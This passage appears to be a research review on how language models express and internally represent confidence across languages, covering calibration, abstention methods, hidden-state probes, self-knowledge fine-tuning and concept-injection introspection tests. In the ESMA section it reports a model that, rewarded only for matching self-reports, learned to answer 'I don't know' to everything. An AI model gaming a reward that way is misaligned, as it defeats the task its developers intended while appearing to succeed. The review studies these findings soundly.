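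Model size may matter mainly through accuracy. Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, tested 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters in English. Median stated confidence was between 80% and 100% for every model and task. The larger models were better calibrated because their accuracy rose towards that level. If a model states the same confidence $c$ in every language, and $c$ is above its accuracy, then

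$$\text{ECE}_{\text{Marathi}} - \text{ECE}_{\text{English}} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{English}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{Marathi}}$$

Suppose two models always state 90% confidence. If the larger one gets 80% right in English and 78% in Marathi, its ECE gap between the languages is 2 points. If the smaller one gets 60% and 40% right, its gap is 20 points. Neither model's confidence reflects any self-knowledge. GPT-5.4's confidence did vary with the question, but its average may have stayed the same across languages. Kale doesn't report the accuracy figures needed to check this.

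Confidence that stays high also limits a common correction, temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds of each confidence value by a constant. This can lower a value of 90% towards 50% but never below 50%. Shen shows that if a model always states more than 50% and is right less than half the time, no temperature can calibrate it. For a model with 32% accuracy, as LLaMA3 has in Swahili, ECE would stay above 18%. A correction that also shifts every value up or down avoids this limit.

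Size alone is unlikely to explain the contrast, since the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA was no better calibrated at its final layer than the small one. Training can make a large difference among models of similar size. Du and colleagues found that eight models built on the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.8 lost 14 to 18 points of accuracy in Tamil, while the other 17 models they tested, all of roughly comparable size, lost 3 to 6.

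The kind of question also has a clear effect. In the same tests, accuracy and confidence both fell by 1.4 points outside English on reasoning tasks, but on knowledge questions accuracy fell by 6.5 points and confidence by only 3.3. However, this doesn't explain GPT-5.4's result, because its calibration changed little on trivia as well as on maths and logic.

The evidence therefore shows that both the method and the kind of question can change the gap between languages. We can't tell from it how much GPT-5.4's size contributes to its small gap. To measure that, researchers would need to compare the confidence that small and large models from one family state on the same translated questions.

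### How people read certainty phrases

Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, studied phrases such as "I think" and "it's definitely" in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin. They asked GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models 7,494 multiple-choice questions in each language, three times each. Every prompt contained ten solved examples, half with confident phrases and half with uncertain ones. People recruited for each language supplied the phrases.

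Three annotators per language rated the certainty of GPT-4o's phrases from 1 to 7. The researchers grouped the ratings into weak, moderate and strong, and trained classifiers on them to label the Llama answers. GPT-4o's phrases broadly followed the habits linguists have documented in each language. In Japanese, 59% of the phrases were weak. Strong phrases made up 42% in English, 53% in German and 80% in Mandarin.

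Rathi and colleagues define the overconfidence rate as the share of strongly worded answers that are wrong. The table compares this rate with the share of all answers that are wrong.

| Language | GPT-4o, all answers | GPT-4o, strong phrases | Llama 8B, all answers | Llama 8B, strong phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 19.0% | 11.3% | 40.6% | 38.0% |
| French | 23.7% | 16.0% | 62.8% | 62.7% |
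| German | 22.2% | 15.4% | 77.0% | 76.8% |
| Japanese | 22.9% | 14.9% | 68.7% | 69.6% |

In Mandarin, about 18% of GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were wrong. GPT-4o made fewer mistakes when it used a strong phrase, so its wording gave some indication of whether an answer was correct. Llama's wording gave almost none, and its overconfidence rate varied between languages mainly because its accuracy did. Llama's accuracy in German was below chance, which suggests a problem with the prompts or the translated questions.

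The examples encouraged the wording that these figures describe. Models rarely add certainty phrases unless prompted, and even with these examples GPT-4o often failed to produce one. It wrote a phrase in the required form in 89% of its French responses, 29% of its English ones and 23% of its Mandarin ones.

To find out how people react to the phrases, the researchers recruited 45 bilingual speakers each for French, German and Japanese. Participants saw 30 hard geography questions in English and 30 in the other language, each with only the opening of an AI response, such as "It is most likely". For each question, they chose whether to use the response or look up the answer later.

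Participants relied on strongly worded responses 79% of the time in Japanese, 66% in English, 62% in German and 55% in French. They also relied on weak and moderate phrases more in Japanese than in English. People used to frequent hedging may treat hedges as politeness and give them less weight as warnings, so more hedging in Japanese doesn't necessarily protect users.

Rathi and colleagues multiplied people's reliance on strong phrases by the model's overconfidence rate to estimate how often people would accept a wrong, strongly worded answer. For GPT-4o, the estimate was 7.5% in English and 11.7% in Japanese. It combines reliance measured on geography questions with errors measured on exam questions. It also leaves out wrong answers with weak phrases, which Japanese speakers also relied on more than English speakers did.

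### Deciding when not to answer

A system can decline to answer when the model is likely to be wrong, which avoids the problem of wording. *CausalAbstain* (Sun, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) bases that decision on the model's own multilingual feedback. The model answers a question, then judges three times whether its answer is true or false. It then writes feedback on the answer three times in each of several related languages, and judges the answer again after each piece of feedback.

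The method treats the judgments as probability distributions and compares two effects, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), a measure of how far apart two distributions are:

$$\text{direct} = \text{JSD}(D, D_0), \qquad \text{indirect}_i = \text{JSD}(D_i, D)$$

Here $D$ comes from the judgments without feedback, $D_i$ from those with feedback in language $i$, and $D_0$ is an even split between true and false. If the direct effect is at least as large as the indirect one in every language, the method ignores the feedback and takes the majority of the first three judgments. Otherwise, it takes the majority of all the judgments made with feedback, and abstains if most of them are "false".

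Each condition has only three judgments, so if the first three agree, the method uses feedback only when feedback in at least one language reverses the majority. If they split two to one, any change in the count is enough.

Sun and colleagues tested three models in eight languages. They counted a decision as correct if the model kept a right answer or withheld a wrong one. With GPT-4o on translated MMLU, CausalAbstain made the correct decision 73.8% of the time, compared with 72.5% for an earlier method that used multilingual feedback without this selection. The gain came from Bengali, Telugu, Nepali and Kannada, where the average rose from 66.0% to 68.7%. In the four languages with more training text, CausalAbstain did slightly worse than the earlier method. CausalAbstain scored best in four of the six combinations of model and benchmark.

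The choice of feedback language also affected scores. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday knowledge, GPT-4o scored 75.4% with feedback in related languages and 72.2% with randomly chosen ones. But ChatGPT did about as well with English feedback alone (58.8%) as with several related languages (58.3%).

The study's main comparison leaves out the simplest alternative, a system that always answers. Under this scoring, that system's score would equal its accuracy. CausalAbstain scored 76.5% in Chinese. GPT-4o answered 75.8% of Mandarin questions correctly in tests by Rathi and colleagues, which used different questions and translations. This rough comparison suggests that abstention may have added little in Chinese.

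## Internal signals of knowing and not knowing across languages

A model's hidden states may contain information that doesn't reach the output when the model states its confidence or declines to answer. Researchers look for this information with a probe, a small classifier that takes a hidden state and predicts something about the question or answer, such as whether the answer is right.

### Training a probe and moving it to another language

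To train a probe in English, a researcher runs the model on thousands of English questions and labels each one, for example 1 if the model answered correctly and 0 if it did not. The researcher also saves the hidden state $h$ at a chosen layer, usually for the last token of the question or the answer. Many probes are a simple logistic regression:

$$\hat{p} = \sigma(v^\top h + b)$$

Training the probe adjusts the direction $v$ and the constant $b$ to fit the labels, but not the model. To test transfer, the researcher applies the same $v$ and $b$ to hidden states from Bengali questions. If the probe still works, a similar signal lies along a similar direction in both languages.

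A probe can fail to transfer to another language even when the information it uses is still there. Suppose the score $v^\top h + b$ is 2 for every English question the model can answer and −2 for every question it can't. In Bengali, all the scores are 3 higher, so they are 5 and 1. Both are positive, so the probe predicts that the model can answer every question. If the model can answer only half of them, the probe's accuracy is 50%, although its AUROC is still 1.0. Subtracting 3 from each score would bring the accuracy back to 100%.

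### Questions without a good answer

Xiao, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing LLMs' Knowledge Boundary Cognition Across Languages*, trained probes to recognise questions that a model should not try to answer directly. They built three sets:

- **False premises:** Annotators gave each question a partner with the opposite kind of premise. "When did Google release ChatGPT?" has a false premise, and the same question about OpenAI has a true one. GPT-4o translated the pairs into Chinese, Vietnamese, Thai, Indonesian, Malay, Khmer and Lao, and linguists checked the results.
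- **Invented names:** The unanswerable questions, in English and four Asian languages, concern people, places, events and works that don't exist. Some are ordinary questions with a fictional name swapped in, and GPT-4o wrote the others.
- **True and false statements:** GPT-4o translated English statements on six topics into seven languages.

These labels depend on the question, not on what a particular model knows. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, object to similar labels in an earlier dataset because sorting such questions tests reading comprehension more than self-knowledge. Spotting a false premise takes some knowledge, but the question about Google gets the same label even for a model that has no knowledge of ChatGPT. Questions about invented names come closer to testing self-knowledge, since no model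 can have learned about them. In part of that set, though, GPT-4o wrote the unanswerable questions while the answerable ones came from existing datasets, so a probe could do well by telling the two styles apart.

Xiao and colleagues trained a separate probe for each layer and language, using the last token of the question, and tested each one on every other language. In Qwen2.5-7B, probes transferred worst at the third layer and best at the 19th of 28. In Llama 3.1, they transferred best around the middle layers. In both models, transfer worsened again near the output, as we would expect if the middle layers hold concepts shared across languages. Even at Qwen's best layer, a probe trained on English false-premise questions fell from 89% accuracy in English to 79% in Khmer. Probes trained on Khmer lost much less accuracy when applied to other languages.

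### Aligning the languages without training the model

The simplest correction in the study, mean-shifting, moves each hidden state by the difference between the average states of the two languages:

$$h' = h + (\mu_{\text{source}} - \mu_{\text{target}})$$

In a test with English, Thai and Chinese, this raised transfer accuracy from 53.1% to 75.6% at layer 4, but only from 86.0% to 86.5% at layer 18. The averages don't have to come from translated questions. With about 7,000 unrelated questions per language, accuracy was 72.0% at layer 4 and 86.6% at layer 18.

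For a linear probe, mean-shifting adds the same constant to every score, as in the Bengali example, so it can improve accuracy without improving how the probe ranks questions. Xiao and colleagues report accuracy, so their gains may partly come from correcting the probe's threshold.

The second method, linear projection, fits a matrix that maps the hidden states of translated questions onto those of the originals:

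$$W = \arg\min_W \lVert X_{\text{source}} - X_{\text{target}}W \rVert_F^2$$

It needs a few hundred translated pairs, and it nearly closed the remaining gap to probes trained in the target language. In Qwen2.5-14B, the best results were 88.2% for Khmer, from a Malay probe, and 86.6% for Lao, from a Thai probe. These are the best of many combinations of layer and language, so they may be slightly too high.

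Probes trained on Khmer did better on other languages projected into the Khmer space than on Khmer itself. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the projection removes irrelevant detail from the stronger languages. A simpler possibility is that the model understands questions in those languages better, which makes its internal states for them easier to separate in any space.

They also fine-tuned models to translate questions, without labels showing which were answerable. After Qwen2.5-7B was trained to translate from Khmer into English, average probe accuracy at the best layer rose by 2.3 points to 88%. In Llama 3.1's upper layers, accuracy rose by more than 10 points after training on Khmer and Thai or on Lao and English. On the set with invented names, accuracy rose from 93.6% to 95.9% in Chinese but changed by less than half a point in the other four languages. Xiao and colleagues speculate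 that unanswerable questions in a weak language activate safeguards in the model's strongest one, but the accuracy figures don't test that explanation.

### Confidence in a model's own answers

*Shared Doubt* comes closer to measuring self-knowledge because its labels depend on whether the model's own answer was right. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B gave short answers to factual questions, and GPT-4.1 models graded them. The researchers trained a probe on French to predict these grades from a learned average of all the layers, then applied it to five other languages.

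On MKQA, a probe trained on French hidden states from the end of Qwen3's answer had an AUROC of 0.82 in both French and Spanish, 0.80 in Russian, 0.73 in Polish, 0.70 in English and 0.64 in Japanese. A probe trained on Japanese reached 0.87 there, so the hidden states held the information and most of the Japanese drop came from the transfer. A simpler French probe, based only on the average hidden states for right and wrong answers, scored 0.83 in Japanese. With Llama, the simpler probe did worse than the first, at 0.62 against 0.77. How well a signal appears to transfer therefore depends partly on the probe's design.

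Averaging the probabilities of the answer's tokens requires no training, and it ranked Qwen3's answers about as well as the probe did in Spanish and Russian, and much better in Japanese (0.81). The probe's main advantage was calibration, with an ECE of 16% in Russian compared with 62% for token probability. But Qwen3 got only 13% of the Russian questions right, so assigning 0% confidence to every answer would have given an ECE of 13%.

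Calibration can also fail when ranking transfers well. Llama's answers were about as accurate in Spanish (24%) as in French (27%), and the French probe still had an AUROC of 0.77 in Spanish, but its ECE rose from 11% to 54%. As in the Bengali example, most scores seem to have shifted upwards. This is an exception to the study's general finding that calibration transfers best between languages with similar accuracy.

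### Supplied answers and mixed sentences

In *MultiHaluDet*, Alvi, Sayeedi and Sayeedi (2026) built a much more complex detector. It summarises the hidden state at each of 32 sampled layers with statistics such as its length and spread. A small transformer processes the sequence of summaries, and an ensemble of six classifiers makes the final prediction. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash to translate two English test sets into French, Bangla and Amharic, and kept the English labels.

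With Mistral-7B on HaluEval, a set of correct and hallucinated answers, the detector's AUROC was 0.984 in English, 0.962 in French, 0.891 in Bangla and 0.785 in Amharic, where the best earlier method scored 0.623. The detector works in several languages, but it is unclear from the paper whether it was trained only on English data, so these results are weak evidence of transfer from English to other languages.

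They are weaker still as evidence of self-knowledge, because Mistral was given answers that it had not written. In the second set, the right answers were TriviaQA's reference answers and the wrong ones came from another model, Gemma-2-2B, so a detector might pick up differences in style. *Grounding Probes* (2026) also found that one model's hidden states can be used to detect hallucinations in text written by other models. Spotting someone else's mistake uses knowledge of the subject, which is different from knowing when to doubt oneself.

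Singh (2026), in *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?*, tested Hinglish, the mixture of Hindi and English that many people in South Asia type to chatbots. Singh could not obtain natural examples, so he made 2,242 synthetic ones from Hindi passages and questions, keeping the grammar and aiming to replace 40% of the nouns, verbs and other content words with English ones. Three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters answered the questions using the passages. On Hinglish, probes trained on English had an AUROC of 0.876 to 0.939, and probes trained on Hindi had an AUROC of 0.939 to 0.991.

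The Hindi probes were trained on the Hindi originals of the questions in the Hinglish test, while the English probes were trained on translations of only some of them. This overlap gave the Hindi probes an unfair advantage. It could explain why they did better than the English probes in every comparison, and why they sometimes beat probes trained on Hinglish.

The labels are also doubtful. Singh counted an answer as faithful if its words overlapped enough with a reference answer. Mistral's answers met this standard 60.9% of the time in English but in only 17 of 2,242 cases in Hindi, which is surprisingly low when the passage contains the answer. If Mistral often answered Hindi questions correctly but in English, its answers would have had almost no overlap with the Hindi references, and the probe might have learned to recognise the language of the answer. Llama's results were less extreme,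 with 24% of its Hindi answers counted as faithful, and its probes still transferred at 0.898 or better.

| Study | Answers the probe judges | Source of labels | Transfer tested | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Shared Doubt* | The model's own | GPT-4.1 models | French to five languages | 0.64–0.82 (Qwen3, MKQA) |
| Alvi and colleagues | Supplied | English labels kept after translation | Unclear | 0.785–0.962 outside English (Mistral, HaluEval) |
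| Singh | The model's own | Word overlap with a reference | Hindi or English to Hinglish | 0.876–0.991 |

*Shared Doubt* gives the best evidence that a signal about a model's own answers transfers between languages, although its scores are the lowest of the three.

### Topic, difficulty and wording

A probe can predict mistakes from the question alone. Suppose half the questions are about science and half about history, and a model gets 80% of the science questions right and 20% of the history ones. A probe that recognises only the topic gives every science question the same high score and every history question the same low one. Its AUROC is

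$$0.8 \times 0.8 + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.2 \times 0.8) = 0.80$$

This is almost as high as the French result in *Shared Doubt*, although the probe uses no information about the model's knowledge of any particular fact. Translation doesn't change the topic, so this shortcut would transfer very well to other languages.

Seo and colleagues found this kind of imbalance in ParaRel, a set of factual questions on which LLaMA-3-8B's success rate varied greatly by subject. They propose estimating self-knowledge by taking a predictor's overall performance and subtracting an estimate of how well it can do from question information alone. In their English tests, existing detectors relied heavily on the shortcuts.

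*Shared Doubt* contains a partial check on whether the probe detects more than topic and difficulty. On MKQA, the French probe's AUROC was 0.73 at the end of the question, before Qwen3 had written anything, and 0.82 at the end of the answer. Topic and difficulty could account for much of the first figure, but the increase must come from something that happened while the model was answering. A stricter test would hold the topic constant by taking questions that a model gets right in one language and wrong in another, and checking whether the probe's score falls in the language where the model fails.

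Wording seems a less likely explanation, at least for probes that detect whether a statement is true. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) trained classifiers on the words alone and found them close to chance on most English truth datasets. In one case, probes trained on comparisons of numbers were 97% accurate on statements about Spanish translations, compared with 49% for the wording classifier.

But a probe can rely on something other than truth even when surface wording doesn't reveal the answer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes from layers 4 to 10 classified simple statements almost perfectly but got nearly all the negated versions wrong. They may have detected that two things belong together, such as a city and its country, without accounting for the "not". Such a probe could also transfer from English to Bengali and would fail there on the same negated statements.

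Translation errors are more likely to hide a signal than to create one, because mistranslated items with the wrong label lower a good probe's score. Translation would inflate the results only if it affected true and false statements differently, for example by making false statements sound more awkward.

### Information present and information used

Even a perfect probe would show only that a hidden state contains the information. The probe is trained to find whatever direction best fits the labels, and the model's later layers may not use that direction. Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues (2026) give an example with invented numbers in *Fair Fact-Checking*. The model's output depends only on the first number in each state. Two true Arabic claims have the states (4, 7) and (6, 7), and two false ones have (4, 3) and (6, 3). A probe can separate them perfectly using the second number, but the model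 produces the same pair of outputs for the true claims as for the false ones.

A similar pattern appeared in real models. Eight models with 3 to 70 billion parameters judged 1,500 claims as true or false, with each claim presented in eight languages. In Arabic, Llama-3.2-3B's verdicts had an AUROC of 0.523, barely above chance, while a probe on the same model's hidden states reached 0.871.

To find out whether the model could use this information, the researchers rotated and shifted the Arabic states so that they lined up with the English ones:

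$$h \leftarrow (h - \mu_{\text{Arabic}})R + \mu_{\text{English}}$$

They fitted the rotation $R$ to 750 pairs of translated claims and used the truth labels only to choose the layers. A rotation can be reversed exactly, so it adds no information about whether a claim is true. After the change, the model's own verdicts reached 0.841 on held-out claims. The original model therefore had much of the relevant information in Arabic but failed to use it.

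Controls support this reading. Averaged over all models and non-English languages, AUROC rose from 0.820 to 0.853 with the correct rotation. It fell to 0.621 when the researchers shuffled the claim pairs, and to 0.658 with a random rotation. An unrestricted linear map lowered it to 0.786, even though a similar map worked well for Xiao and colleagues. Their map only had to preserve the information a probe needed, whereas here the rest of the model had to process the altered state.

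Ahmad and colleagues then divided the average gap between English and the other languages into two parts:

$$\underbrace{(\text{probe}_{\text{en}} - \text{probe}_{\text{other}})}_{0.026} + \underbrace{(\text{probe}_{\text{other}} - \text{verdict}_{\text{other}}) - (\text{probe}_{\text{en}} - \text{verdict}_{\text{en}})}_{0.021} \approx 0.046$$

The first part is information that is less clear in the hidden states outside English. The second is information that the model fails to use, beyond what it fails to use in English. The split depends on the probe, because a better one might find more information in either language. The correction also didn't work everywhere. DeepSeek-67B's Arabic AUROC rose only from 0.642 to 0.658.

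Xiao and colleagues also argue that models underuse what they know, but their evidence is less direct. They told models that a question might have a false premise and measured how many false-premise questions the models handled correctly. With this hint, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's share rose from 19.7% to 44.2% in Vietnamese, but only from 8.2% to 11.6% in Khmer and from 0.7% to 2.0% in Lao. The hint could have produced these gains by making the model more likely to call any premise false, and the comparison can't rule this out because it leaves out questions with true premises.

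Changing a hidden state along the probe's direction better tests whether the model uses that direction. In *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026), adding a direction for negation computed from English text introduced negation in 48% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and language. Removing the direction eliminated negation in 77% to 99% of cases. This is causal evidence that the models have a usable signal for negation that is shared across languages.

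Transfer accuracy doesn't reliably predict the size of such effects. Rahbar (2026), in *The Score Is Not the Structure*, trained probes for subject-verb agreement in 17 languages. The probes were less accurate when transferred between more distant languages (a correlation of −0.66). But adding one language's direction while the model processed another strengthened the model's preference for grammatical sentences, and the size of this effect showed no clear trend with distance. Some of the fall in accuracy may have come from the probes themselves, since those for Hindi, Urdu, Turkish and Arabic were no better than chance even in their own language.

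In the closest comparable test for confidence, Mazzaccara and colleagues strengthened English uncertainty features in Qwen3-4B, which made it hedge more in Chinese and Italian. *Shared Doubt* did not change the model's hidden states while it answered, so its probe could be detecting a signal that the model also uses when it states its confidence, or one that has no effect on what it says. Moving the hidden states along the French probe's direction and then asking for a confidence rating in Japanese would help show which.

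## Self-assessment and introspection experiments outside English

A probe like those trained by Xiao and colleagues can find a signal in Khmer that the model never states in its output. Testing whether a model can report on itself requires asking it. Researchers have asked models whether they know an answer, and have changed models' internal states to test whether they can detect the change. Only the first kind of test seems to have been run outside English.

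### Training a model to report what it knows

Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, put each trivia question to a model in two separate conversations. In one they asked for the answer, and in the other they asked whether the model knew the answer, allowing only "Yes" or "No". Because the conversations were separate, the model couldn't reread its answer to judge whether it knew it.

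Their measure, type-2 d′ ("d-prime"), comes from psychology, where "type 2" refers to judgments about one's own answers. Let $H$ be the share of correctly answered questions for which the model says "Yes", and $F$ the share of wrongly answered ones for which it also says "Yes". Then

$$d'_{\text{type2}} = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(F)$$

The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. For example, 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Park and colleagues treat a d′ of 0 as chance, 1.0 as moderate and 2.5 as near-perfect.

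Suppose that, when asked whether it knows an answer, a model outputs "Yes" for 80% of the questions it gets right and 40% of those it gets wrong. Its d′ is 0.84 − (−0.25), or about 1.1. A model that outputs "Yes" less often, at rates of 50% and 14%, also has a d′ of about 1.1. A model that outputs "Yes" 90% of the time for both groups of questions has a d′ of 0.

The share of questions on which a model's self-report matches its result can be a misleading measure of self-knowledge. Gemini 3 Flash's self-reports matched its results on 90.7% of questions, the highest rate among three commercial models. But it answered 92.7% of the questions correctly, so it would have scored higher by always saying "Yes". Its d′, which measures how well its self-reports distinguish the questions it gets right from those it gets wrong, was the lowest of the three at 0.68, compared with 0.94 for GPT-5.2 and 0.95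 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

To improve d′, the researchers developed a training method called ESMA (Evolution Strategy for Metacognitive Alignment). In each round, it makes 32 copies of the model, adds a small random change $\epsilon_i$ to the parameters of each copy, and puts both prompts to every copy for 256 trivia questions. A copy gets one point for a right answer and one for a self-report that matches the result. The method then moves the original parameters $\theta$ towards the changes that scored well:

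$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,\frac{1}{32}\sum_{i=1}^{32} \hat{F}_i\,\epsilon_i$$

Here $\hat{F}_i$ is the copy's score relative to the others, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. Training lasts 750 rounds. The point for right answers was necessary because, when the researchers rewarded only matching self-reports, the model learned to answer "I don't know" to everything and then correctly report that it didn't know.

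On English trivia, ESMA raised d′ from 0.20 to 0.93 for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and from 0.29 to 1.02 for the 3-billion-parameter version. The researchers also taught the smaller model the answers to half of a set of questions about invented events. ESMA training on ordinary trivia then raised its d′ on the invented events from 0.20 to 0.65. This is better evidence of self-knowledge than the trivia scores, because an outsider who didn't know which answers the model had been taught would have little basis for predicting which questions it could answer.

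### English training tested in Chinese, Korean and Spanish

Park and colleagues then tested the English-trained models on MKQA questions in three other languages, with no further training.

| Qwen2.5 model | Language | d′ before | d′ after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | Chinese | 0.08 | 0.29 | 6.8% | 5.9% |
| | Korean | 0.27 | 0.42 | 2.8% | 2.0% |
| | Spanish | 0.49 | 0.63 | 10.0% | 8.2% |
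| 3B | Chinese | 0.50 | 0.56 | 4.7% | 8.0% |
| | Korean | 0.26 | 0.38 | 1.8% | 3.9% |
| | Spanish | 0.44 | 0.72 | 4.8% | 10.5% |

All six scores rose, by 0.16 on average, compared with 0.73 on English TriviaQA. That comparison exaggerates the loss from changing language, because the questions changed too. On NQ Open, an English set drawn from the same question collection as MKQA, the gains were 0.60 and 0.50. The models were also more accurate on NQ Open, at 12% to 23%. The study reports no English results on MKQA. With accuracy as low as 2% in Korean, the hit rate depends on very few right answers, so the smaller gains may be noise.

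A higher d′ did not always mean fewer false claims of knowledge. If $a$ is accuracy, the share of self-reports that match the result is

$$aH + (1-a)(1-F)$$

The study reports this share along with $a$ and d′, so $F$ can be calculated. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, training reduced the share of wrongly answered questions that the model claimed to know from 50% to 23% in English and from about 84% to 65% in Spanish. It raised the share from about 25% to 36% in Korean and from 93% to 97% in Chinese. The Chinese self-reports became slightly more informative, but the model still claimed to know the answer to almost every question.

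Park and colleagues designed the test to check whether the gains depended on English wording, in which case they should have disappeared in other languages. They do not claim that the skill is independent of language. They also note that a model can fail a translated question for reasons unrelated to self-knowledge, such as weaker understanding or trouble retrieving the right keyword.

The whole prompt changed language, including the words for "Yes" and "No". Asking in English whether the model knows the answer to a Chinese question, and vice versa, would help show which part of the prompt caused the smaller gains.

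### Injecting a concept

A model's "Yes" may still reflect how easy a question looks. A researcher can test whether a self-report depends on an internal state by changing the state and seeing whether the report changes. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic did this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, using a method called concept injection.

Lindsey computed a steering vector for the concept "all caps" from a prompt in capital letters and a control prompt. Lindsey told Claude Opus 4.1 that a researcher might inject "thoughts" into it, added the vector to its hidden states at one layer, and asked whether it detected anything. The model reported an injected thought that seemed related to loudness or shouting. It did so before writing anything that could have revealed the concept, so it wasn't just inferring the injection from its own output.

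Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named an injected concept about 20% of the time at the best layer and strength, and the other Claude models did so less often. According to *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), the production models made no false reports in 100 trials without an injection.

In another experiment, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", as the model's reply, then asked the model about it without mentioning injected thoughts. The model called the word an accident. But when Lindsey also added the "bread" direction to the model's earlier activations, the model accepted the word as intended. The model's account of its intentions therefore depended partly on its earlier internal state.

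### How much the prompt matters

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open-weight model. They injected a concept while the model processed the first exchange of a conversation and stopped the injection before asking about it. The injection could therefore affect the answer only through what the model had stored about the earlier text.

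When researchers asked only whether a concept had been injected, the probability of "yes" was 0.3% with an injection and 0.2% without one. They then added a document that explained how a model might access its earlier internal states and quoted the abstract of Lindsey's paper. The probability rose to 39.9% with an injection but only 0.8% without one.

The logit lens showed a strong "yes" signal around layers 58 to 62 of 64, which faded before the output. Although the conversation was in English, the researchers counted the Chinese word 是 ("yes") as part of this signal. A multilingual test that looked only for words in the prompt's language could miss part of the signal.

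The researchers tried 24 combinations of question wording and background document. Average accuracy on trials with and without an injection ranged from 50.1%, about chance, to 84%. The best result came from pairing a vague question about whether a concept seemed salient with meaningless filler text. In Llama-3.3-70B, the explanatory document instead lowered accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%. A single translation of such a prompt would therefore not be enough to compare languages.

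### Introspection or a reaction to something unusual?

One objection is that injecting a concept may just make a model more likely to say "yes". *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found this problem in small models, using control questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. In Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, injection changed the answers to such questions by less than 0.2 percentage points, but by up to 25.8 points on questions the model often got wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids.

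In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) used controls closer to the original question. They injected 821 concepts into Qwen3-235B and a 405-billion-parameter Llama model. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to report an injection in another model as in itself. At other layers, it reported injections in itself more often than in another model, but some of its claims were still false. In one setting, 29% of its responses included the claim that it felt as though it had hands.

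The models also often detected an injection without correctly identifying the injected concept. Qwen's detection rate reached 53.9% at its best layer, while its rate of correct identification never exceeded 13.9%. Of the wrong concepts it named, 75% were "apple". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that models can detect that something is unusual without reliable access to its content. They consider this a form of introspection, similar to when a person notices an odd state and invents an explanation for it.

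*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) sets two conditions for introspection in a strong sense. The model's report must depend on its internal states in a way that the input alone can't explain, and the model must represent something about its own state as well as react to it. A simple rule could report tampering whenever a hidden state became unusually large without meeting the second condition.

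To test what models detect, Singh and colleagues added trials that changed only the prompt, such as by telling the model it was obsessed with a certain concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B often reported these trials as injections. Even when "manipulated text" was offered as a separate option, the models failed to distinguish prompt changes from injections. The researchers conclude that the models may be sensitive to anything irregular, but not that models cannot introspect.

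Some later experiments answer the "yes"-bias objection more convincingly than this one. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) injected a concept at one of ten positions in the text and asked the model which one. A tendency to say "yes" doesn't help with this question, and all three models tested beat the 10% expected from guessing. They did poorly when the concept appeared as an ordinary word in the text, so the word's content alone did not explain their success.

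*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traced how Gemma3-27B detects injections. Some features promote a default answer of "no", and an injection activates features earlier in the model that suppress them. This is more complex than directly promoting "yes", but still compatible with anomaly detection. The same mechanism may also be useful outside artificial tests. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) found that, in models fine-tuned to introspect, components involved in detecting anomalies also help to report signals that arise without an injection.

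There is therefore good evidence that some models can report changes to their internal states, but little evidence that they monitor those states in the strong sense Singh and colleagues describe. Researchers can compare languages without settling that dispute by testing whether the same internal change leads to the same report in each language.

### Would the ability transfer to another language?

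No published study appears to have run a concept-injection test in a language other than English. Existing results give some reasons to expect the English findings to transfer to other languages and some reasons to doubt it.

If models detect a general disturbance, detection may not depend much on language. The directions also seem likely to transfer between languages. *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation* (2026) found that directions for features such as metaphor and irony share effective components across six languages. A direction for "bread" computed from Spanish text would probably keep some of its meaning when the model works in English.

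The tendency to report a detection may transfer less well. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* found that the ability appears after preference training, which teaches a model to favour some responses over others. Before that training, the models reported injections about as often when there were none as when there was one. The ability was also most reliable when the model answered as its usual assistant character. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) gives a reason to think this reliability could vary with the language of the conversation. A model might detect an injection equally well in English and Swahili but be more likely to deny it in one of them.

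Self-prediction, in which a model predicts its own behaviour, also appears untested outside English, and the English evidence is mixed. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes an experiment by Binder and colleagues in which a fine-tuned model predicted its own responses better than a second model trained on records of them did. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) also reports that frontier models have privileged access to their own behaviour. But *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) found that a model's judgments about sentences matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of a nearly identical model. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that training can improve a model's predictions about a single prompt without improving its knowledge of how it generally behaves.

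### An experiment that varies three languages

A multilingual injection test should independently vary the language of the prompt, the language of the text used to compute the concept's direction, and the language of the model's report. Testing English, Spanish, Chinese and Swahili in each role gives 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 combinations. Gemma3-27B would be a reasonable first choice because it is open-weight, was trained on many languages, and detects injections in English.

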